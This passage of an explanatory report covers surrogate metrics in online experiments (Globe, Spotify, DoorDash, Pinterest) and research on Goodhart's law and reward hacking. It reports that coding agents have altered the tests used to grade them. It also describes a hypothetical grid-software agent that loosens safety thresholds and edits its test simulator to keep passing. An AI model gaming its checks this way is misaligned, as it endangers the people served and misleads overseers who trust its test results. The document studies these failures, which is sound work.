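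The paper concludes that the two policies perform alike and that the test rules out large losses. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the confidence interval implies a standard error of about $7. A real loss would have had to reach about $15 per subscriber, or $670,000 across the experiment, for the test to have an even chance of detecting it. The researchers held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would include only about 160 of the discounted subscribers. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, also warn that this comparison had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real difference. One of them, Dean Eckles, helped to run the *Globe* experiments.

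The evidence that the index beats early revenue is somewhat stronger. The index-based policies clearly improved on offering no discount once they used at least two months of data, while the revenue-based policies did not. But this evidence comes from one experiment with one kind of discount. The researchers also compared their two experiments and found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and their revenue had changed within a year, so they trained the later policy only on data from the second experiment.

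### Spotify's impatient bandits

Spotify's method for recommending podcasts updates its forecast every day, whereas the *Globe* waited six months and then trained on a fixed forecast. When a listener discovers a show, the reward is the number of days they listen to it over the next 60. This is a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each trajectory has one decision, here which show to recommend.

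Part of the 60-day reward can be observed each day, when the listener either comes back or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues use a Bayesian filter to forecast the full reward from these daily observations. Before a new show has any listeners, the filter starts from a prior, an initial estimate based on how listening to past shows developed over 60 days. The prior includes the average level of listening on each day, how much shows differ, and how strongly early days predict later ones. As each day's data arrives, the filter raises or lowers its forecast for the show and narrows the uncertainty.

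Suppose past shows averaged 8 listening days per listener over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 3 between shows. In the first ten days they averaged 3 listening days, with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two figures was 0.9. A new show averages 4 days among thousands of listeners in its first ten days, which is one standard deviation above the mean. Its 60-day forecast rises from 8 to 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 10.7, and the standard deviation of the forecast falls from 3 to 3 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.3. If the show had only ten listeners, whose individual figures varied with a standard deviation of 2, the same average would be weaker evidence, and the forecast would rise only to 9.9, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

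The researchers then use Thompson sampling to choose which show to recommend. The algorithm draws one plausible value at random for each show from the filter's current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. Always recommending the show with the highest forecast would neglect shows that have had few listeners so far, some of which may be excellent. If show A has a forecast of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and show B has a forecast of 9 with a standard deviation of 2, B has the higher draw about 31 per cent of the time. As listeners try B, its estimate narrows, and the algorithm either starts to favour B over A or stops recommending B.

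Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the algorithm can lose per user by not recommending the best show. This limit is lower than the one for an algorithm that waits for complete rewards, in proportion to the uncertainty that early listening removes. In the example with thousands of listeners, where the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1.3, the limit is about 44 per cent of the one for the algorithm that waits. If early listening predicted nothing, the two limits would be the same.

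The filter treats early listening as an imperfect predictor of the later outcome, whereas the surrogate index treats its early measurements as a full substitute for it. The filter also adds data from later days as they arrive. If a new kind of show holds listeners' interest for ten days and then loses it, the filter will overrate the show at first, but the error will shrink over the following weeks. The filter assumes that new shows resemble past ones, and its prior strongly affected the results. In simulations based on real listening records, the algorithm with an uninformative prior did about as badly as one that ignored early listening and waited 60 days.

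With the proper prior, the algorithm with the filter did only slightly worse in these simulations than an imaginary algorithm that learned every reward immediately. An algorithm trained on whether listeners came back on the second day kept making poor choices however long it ran. In another simulation, one of the 60 available shows was replaced every day. Waiting for complete rewards then worked no better than using the second-day measurement, because shows disappeared as fast as their results came in. The algorithm with the filter lost less than half as much reward as either of these methods.

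Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users, changing the order of the podcasts on a home-page shelf that displays only shows the user hasn't heard. Both versions ranked shows by multiplying the chance that the user would try a show by the number of days they were then likely to listen. The old version estimated those days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave every newer show the same default. The new version used the filter to estimate them.

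Under the new version, users who saw a recommendation for a recently released show were almost 30 per cent more likely to try it. For these shows, listening days and minutes over the next 60 days, per recommendation seen, rose by more than 50 per cent. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7 per cent and minutes by more than 10 per cent, but slightly fewer recommendations led anyone to try a show, so the new version would have looked slightly worse if judged by first listens alone.

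This is stronger evidence than the *Globe*'s because Spotify measured the real 60-day outcome on a very large number of people. But it supports only the filter, not the whole algorithm. The live version didn't test Thompson sampling, since it always ranked shows by their average forecast and did no deliberate exploration. The results also include only listening that began on the shelf, some of which may have replaced other listening.

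### How often early and late effects disagree

In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published a report on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The typical problem they discussed was how to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict a new ranking algorithm's effect on daily users six months later.

Most participants said that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run, and that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. Netflix researchers compared 200 experiments and found that in 95 per cent of them, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

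Participants also agreed that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to improve on. A company that cares about daily users in six months can measure daily users this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. That number is easy to explain to the people who make decisions, whereas a complicated index can move for reasons nobody understands.

The exceptions fall into three groups. In games, aggressive monetisation can raise revenue now and drive players away later. Pricing experiments can mislead because customers book at different times ahead, so a short test captures an unrepresentative mix of bookings. The third group consists of changes to the quality of content, and the workshop paper gives these cases from Facebook and YouTube:

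| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from some users' rankings | Activity was higher by most measures after a month, with impressions up about 0.4 per cent | Activity was lower after two years |
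| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and rose above that of the comparison group |

In all three, better content or fewer interruptions lowered use at first and raised it later. Search engines can show the same pattern. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, which looks like engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

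The Netflix figure compares results at two weeks with results at two months, so it could miss reversals like the two at Facebook, which were measured after one and two years. Long experiments are also a selective sample, because companies usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and so they seldom learn how those effects would have developed. The participants say that there is little systematic public evidence about how effects change over time. The claim that reversals are rare is therefore the informed opinion of people who have seen many private results, supported by a few published comparisons.

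Training a policy also requires more of an early metric than agreement about launches. A launch is a choice between two options, and an early metric can lead to the right choice even if it gives the wrong size for the effect. At Pinterest, badges on the app raised daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent in the long run. Launching them was the right decision on either figure. But a policy that had to choose between badges and a change with a steady effect of 4 per cent would choose the badges on the early figures, even though the other change would have the larger long-run effect. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months, so an algorithm that weighed advertising revenue against lost listeners would set the balance wrongly if it trained on the earlier figure.

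This helps reconcile the workshop's view with the other experiments. The *Globe*'s discounts lowered revenue before raising it, and a pricing change like that is one of the cases where the early version of a metric does badly. Spotify's algorithm had to rank 200 shows, and second-day return rates did not rank them well enough. The short-run metric is a sensible default for judging an ordinary product change, but a recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning constantly changes the mix of content, and the known reversals tend to involve content quality.

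### Learning the link from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can avoid the free-time problem by comparing experiments instead of people. The experiments assigned people to groups at random, so free time did not affect who was in each group. If product changes that raised early viewing by an hour also raised later retention by one percentage point, that is evidence of how an extra hour of viewing affects retention when a product change causes it. Bibaut and colleagues develop a statistical method based on this principle, and the workshop's participants broadly preferred it to learning from ordinary records.

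The simplest version of the comparison is biased, though. If the change did nothing in any of 100 experiments, some treatment groups would still include more people with free time by chance, and others fewer, so early viewing and later retention would rise or fall together. A plot of late effects against early ones would then slope upwards even though there were no real effects, and the slope would reproduce the link between viewing and free time that the method was supposed to remove. One remedy is to split the people in each experiment at random into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Both halves share any real effect, but the chance differences between treatment and control groups in one half are independent of those in the other.

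The number of experiments is a harder limit. If an index combines ten early measurements, estimating its weights from experiments alone takes at least ten long experiments, and usually many more, because most product changes have tiny effects. Few companies have that many relevant experiments.

Even in a large collection of experiments, the link between early measurements and the late outcome may vary. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. If Prentice's condition and comparability both held, and the link were linear, the effect of a change should develop over time in the same way as the metric itself. The researchers tested this and rejected it (p = 0.00002). For each of about 1,000 metrics, they then tested whether the 50 past experiments with the most similar early effects had a different link from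 the rest. They found a significant difference for about 77 per cent of the metrics, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected if all the experiments shared one link. The researchers had only daily averages for each experiment, so this is indirect evidence about an index fitted to individual users.

They therefore predict a change's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path and fitting a line to only those experiments. This drops the assumption that every past experiment is a good guide to the new one, but some must still resemble it.

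### When a system trains on the surrogate

So far the surrogate has mostly been used to judge changes that people thought of. When it becomes a reward, training favours whatever raises it. Pinterest, which displays images for people to browse and save, has tried to choose early signals that stay reliable when used this way. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers tried to predict which ones would do so from a single day's behaviour.

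Several signals were linked to either more or less regular use, depending on how the researchers measured them. People who clicked on more images than usual were more likely to become regular users, but so were people who had a long browsing day. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of images displayed and compared the result with the person's own recent habits, a higher click rate than usual was linked to a lower chance of returning regularly. Light browsing across many topics showed the same reversal. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were linked to more regular use under both measures. The company built rewards from these two behaviors, added a penalty for images that people open and abandon almost at once, and reports that the changes improved both engagement and retention in live tests.

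This kind of screening removes signals that only reflect how much someone browsed, but it can't show that getting someone to save an image will bring them back. The researchers also found that people return a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, but they note that this is only an association. People with free time may have longer sessions and also return sooner.

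A surrogate can fail as a target even if past experiments support a causal link to the later outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from a workshop participant, in which a company finds that changes that raised engagement at seven days also tended to raise it at 60 days. The company then tries to raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days.

Suppose the company measures the share of users who open the app on a given day, and in past experiments each extra percentage point on day 7 went with an extra half a point on day 60. The notification raises the day-7 share by 10 points, so the forecast gain on day 60 is 5 points. But the earlier changes raised the day-7 share by giving people something they wanted to come back to, and that reason still applied on day 60. The notification gives them a reason to open the app only on the day it arrives. It goes out every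 seven days, so none arrives on day 60, and by then some users may have muted the app.

The data from the old experiments were correct, and the link they showed may have been causal. But the link held for the kinds of change engineers had tried, and this change worked through a different mechanism. A person proposing this change might notice the trick. A system that controls notification timing and is rewarded for day-7 activity would find the same timing by trial and error.

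The workshop's participants agreed that surrogates generally work only for experiments of the same kind, and that nobody can validate one without running at least some long experiments. Even a few long experiments are useful for checking a surrogate, though not for learning one. Long experiments are harder to interpret when the system keeps changing. If a platform retrains its policy every week, a six-month comparison with an untouched group measures the combined effect of about 26 policies and can't isolate the effect of any one. To measure a single policy's long-term effect, the platform has to freeze a copy of it and keep a random group of users on that copy for the full six months.

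## Why a proxy stops tracking the objective during training

A weekly notification can raise activity on day 7 without raising retention on day 60, even if the two had always moved together before. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the popular version of Goodhart's law in 1997, which holds that a good measure stops being one once people aim for it.

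Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The examples below come from that paper, except for the basketball team, which comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly |
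| Extremal | Optimisation reaches extreme conditions where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings stop tracking wind damage |
| Causal | Intervening on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal, breaks the link | A teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure | In a story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

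All four can affect a news site that trains on clicks. It will pick some headlines that got their clicks by chance. It will find headlines more sensational than any it has published, for which clicks are a poor guide to satisfaction. It can put an article at the top of the page, which brings clicks without improving the article. If it pays writers by the click, they will learn to oversell their articles.

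### How selection favours errors

In a simple case, it is possible to calculate how much a high score overstates the true value. Suppose the news site gives each headline a score M = V + E, where V is how well the article satisfies readers and E is the error in the score. V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so a negative V means a worse article than average. Among headlines with the same score m, one with true value v must have an error of m − v. The values of these headlines are therefore distributed in proportion to

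exp(−v²/2σ_V²) × exp(−(m − v)²/2σ_E²)

where σ_V² and σ_E² are the variances of V and E. This is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak, where v/σ_V² = (m − v)/σ_E². Solving for v gives

E[V | M = m] = m × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

If V and E both have a standard deviation of 1, a headline's expected value is half its score. The top scorer among 100 headlines has an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. Among 10,000 headlines, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. Searching more headlines widens the gap between score and value, but it still finds better headlines.

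Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it apparently the easiest of the four to beat, because a designer can use Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above, to discount high scores. Discounting helps when some scores are noisier than others. If V has a variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected V of 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 1.6, so the lower score is the better choice. But if every score is equally noisy, discounting leaves the ranking unchanged, so training will still favour the same headlines.

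These results assume normal errors, which are almost never extreme, but real errors can have a heavier tail. For instance, a counting bug might occasionally credit a headline with thousands of clicks that nobody made. Suppose V still has a standard deviation of 1, but the probability density of a large error e is proportional to 1/e³. An error of 19 is then only 1.17 times as likely as an error of 20, whereas with normal errors it would be about 300 million times as likely. A score of 20 would be strong evidence of a good headline if errors were normal, because a high value plus a smaller error would be far more likely than a large error alone. With the heavy tail, a large error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so the score is only weak evidence. The expected value at a high score m is about 3/m, which is 0.15 at a score of 20 and 0.03 at a score of 100. With normal errors,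 it would be 10 and 50.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing a headline that scores 100 over one that scores 20 does a little harm, but the chosen headline is still no worse on average than one picked at random.

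### How rewarding one aim can starve another

A proxy can do much more harm than this even if it contains no error. Suppose a helpdesk system has ten units of effort to divide between answering quickly (a units) and answering correctly (b units). The true value of its service is √a + 2√b, so both aims have diminishing returns and correctness matters more. The designers can measure only speed, so the reward is √a.

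| Effort on speed and correctness | Proxy, √a | True value, √a + 2√b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (six units idle) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 and 8 (the best possible split) | 1.41 | 7.07 |

The system starts in the first row. During training, it first puts its idle effort into speed without reducing correctness, so the proxy and the true value rise together. Once no idle effort is left, the system can raise the proxy only by moving effort from correctness to speed. Moving the last two units adds 0.33 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 2.49, leaving the service worse than before training. A designer who checked the system at the second row would have seen that both numbers had risen and would have had no reason to stop training.

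If correctness contributed 2 ln b instead of 2√b, the true value would fall without limit as b approached zero. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in 2020, for proxies that leave out some of the things people care about. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the result applies where each aim has diminishing returns and each further gain in one aim means giving up more of another.

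Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train language models against a reward model, a neural network that learns from examples to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Gao and his colleagues trained reward models to imitate a fixed "gold standard" reward function. As they optimised a language model against one of these reward models, its score under the gold standard rose and then fell. The fall was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had learned from more data.

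*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also describes how a reward model could come to reward a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper warns against extrapolating its curves to more capable systems, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately. Coding agents have since altered the tests used to grade them.

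### Proxies that can never mislead

Some proxies differ from the objective without ever pointing the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Formally, the proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, for which

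J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To increase the proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. It can lose at most 1 point by not cleaning the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

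The proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable once the robot can act randomly. Policy A always cleans only the kitchen, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Policy B cleans only the attic, and does so on a random half of days, so its expected reward is 0.5 under both measures. The proxy therefore ranks B above A, although the owner prefers A.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and if the policy can be random, those frequencies can change by tiny amounts. For almost any pair of rewards, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equally good. This still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered.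 A reward for a narrow task such as cleaning the attic is therefore always hackable relative to everything else its owner wants.

The condition is looser when there is only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes between some of them, provided the policies don't all behave alike. To find one, they gradually change the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The two must tie before they swap, and a reward that ties them doesn't contradict the original ranking. This result is relevant to a hospital that compares three fixed treatment policies. But the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, not that the hospital's own proxy is safe. It also doesn't cover training a neural network, whose parameters can vary continuously.

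A hackable proxy can still lead to the behavior people want. If the cleaning robot earns 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen, the proxy is hackable under the strict definition, yet the highest-scoring policy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. A proxy meets the definition if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never reach that pair. The definition also counts harmless pairs, in which the policy people would prefer scores low on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, which is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its reward wouldn't increase if it did.

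They accept that their definition may be too strict and that experiments are needed to show how often hacking occurs. They cite one earlier study that built proxies by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. They advise designers to treat a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate the policy separately before using it.

### What happens when training reaches a limit

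Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the rise and fall with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

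In a simplified example, a cleaning robot can spend up to ten hours working, x in the attic and y in the kitchen. The owner values an hour in the kitchen twice as much as an hour in the attic, so the true reward is x + 2y, but the designer swapped the weights and the proxy is 2x + y. The robot starts with one hour in each room. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours in the attic for every hour in the kitchen, until the ten hours run out. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic.

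| Stage | Attic and kitchen hours | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The ten hours run out | 6.3 and 3.7 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| End of training | 10 and 0 | 20 | 10 |

The proxy and the true reward point in directions 37 degrees apart. Because this angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the path reaches a face of the solid. There the path has to bend and continue along the surface. In this case the new direction is 108 degrees from the true reward, so the true reward falls. Not every bend causes a fall, but a path through a real task may have many bends, and the true reward could start falling at any of them. The risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

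Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The designer chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The proxy's arrow in the example has length √5, or 2.24, and sin 37° is 0.6, so the threshold is their product, 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the ten hours run out, and 0.71 afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, training stops at the bend, where the true reward is highest.

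The rule often stops training too soon because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the bend would have lost 3.7 of a possible 20 points.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids up to 14 squares wide, and collected 30,400 data points. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented every fall, but using it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one, so the 19.3 per cent figure does not estimate how often proxies fail in real projects.

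The rule also depends on knowing θ. If the designer underestimates θ, training can do as much damage as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The designer could also use that measure to check the policy directly during training.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to work for behaviour they already know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reflects this by defining a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

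One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed makes the self-driving cars block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so the correlation in ordinary driving was based on hardly any cases like this.

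Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm training can do. Let g be the rise in the proxy reward above its level under the reference policy, and G the rise in the true reward. Both are averages per step, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's:

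χ² = Σ μ_new² / μ_ref − 1

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action, and μ is the share of time a policy spends on each one. If the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time on one combination and the new policy spends 10 per cent, with all other shares reduced in proportion, χ² is about 0.8. If r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must then rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. But if training continues until the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations and χ² has reached 24, the lower bound is −1.17, so the true reward may have fallen.

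The bound justifies subtracting a penalty from the proxy during training:

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

and σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The method is therefore safest when training rearranges familiar behaviour, but many people use reinforcement learning to find behaviour nobody has seen before.

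Developers of language models use a similar penalty but measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference policies' probabilities. It grows slowly when the new policy does things that were extremely rare under the reference policy. In the example above, KL is about 0.14. If the reference policy had done the same thing only once in a million times, KL would rise to about 1.1, while χ² would rise to about 10,000. A modest KL penalty can therefore allow nonsensical text that scores well.

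The usual penalty also compares the policies' choices in each situation, but not how often they reach it. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step. Each choice is almost the same, but over time the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range. Comparing how often each policy reaches each blood-sugar level reveals the difference. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

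Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in several settings. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. For language models, the proxy is a small reward model and the "true" reward is a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and diabetes values in thousands.

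| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on behaviour | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in every case. Training with it also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator.

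These results show what a well-tuned penalty can do, because the researchers tried penalties of various strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't identify that strength. The traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators were also known examples of reward hacking, so the results don't show how often an ordinary proxy would fail. The language-model result is the weakest, because the gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't train on the "true" reward in that experiment because they found that it could be hacked too.

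Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the guarantee. They consider every possible true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for the worst case exactly, which gives the bound

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The new term, −g², removes the penalty on the part of the change in behaviour that raised the proxy. With r = 0.8, g = 0.8 and χ² = 0.8, the guaranteed rise in the true reward is 0.40 instead of 0.33. With g = 2 and χ² = 24, the bound is −1.08 instead of −1.17, so the true reward could still fall.

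A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. The worst case is then a short list of weights, which a designer can read to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to. In five environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues trained for the worst case, so this is partly expected, but they also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. Their method offers no protection in situations the reference policy never reaches, because the worst possible reward there can be arbitrarily low.

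### When a capable system has the wrong objective

A policy that does worse than the reference policy may be only slightly worse, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would do little damage, because it would be very unlikely to write a change that anyone would accept.

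Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best a policy can do with no information about the world or people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and leave everything else as it was. The second is the value of the world after a capable system has optimised a reward unrelated to what people want. They expect this value to be close to zero.

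Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. In bits, it is at least

(1/p) × D(T ‖ u)

where T is the threshold, and u is the expected value of optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. D(T ‖ u) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability u. The number p concerns attainability. For any one outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest such chance. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. A proxy that identifies one safe outcome is therefore not enough, and it has to identify roughly 1/p of them so that at least one is likely to be within reach.

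With T = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Specifying millions or billions of them would then be infeasible. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare among all possible outcomes, and on each being very hard to attain.

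The result also depends on how far preferences generalise. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, while still assuming that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping barely helps if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. It helps much more if attainability varies independently within groups. A group of a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, so the factor 1/p falls from a billion to about 1.6.

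In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, optimising some proxy at some strength does better than the uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The law doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, uses two different benchmarks. The upper one is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase does worse than no robot, but it stays close to the upper benchmark. If the benchmarks were 100 and 0, an agent that reduced the value to 10 would have undone nine-tenths of what people had built up. This test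 is much more demanding than Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which any loss compared with the reference policy satisfies.

There is good evidence that many imperfect proxies still lead to improvement. In about four-fifths of the cases Karwowski and colleagues studied, the true reward never fell from its peak, even under the strongest optimisation they used. Skalse and colleagues, who proved that unhackability is a strict condition, wrote in 2022 that practitioners had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. Spotify ranked podcasts using imperfect forecasts of listening, and this still increased the listening it wanted.

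Optimisation strength alone does not explain the disagreement. Karwowski and colleagues' agents came close to maximising the proxy, as Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires, and most did no harm. But the agents' environments had at most a few hundred situations, and most of the proxies included some of the true reward for every situation. Marklund and colleagues consider a world with so many possible outcomes that no proxy could contain useful information about more than a tiny fraction of them. Harm is also less likely if a proxy's errors are small and similar across related outcomes than if the error for each outcome is unrelated to the others.

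Marklund and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world. They suggest that an agent could instead ask about outcomes it is unsure of and revise its objective as it works, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Many current systems run with fixed parameters once deployed, so they may no longer be maximising anything, and the theorem doesn't show whether they are safe.

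These assumptions fit some tasks better than others. A heating controller that can only turn radiators up and down can do few things, and its designers can measure most of the results in advance. The coding agent on the electricity grid can change the sensor thresholds, the simulator and the tests, so its designers can't list everything it might do. A proxy's success with human engineers is therefore much weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

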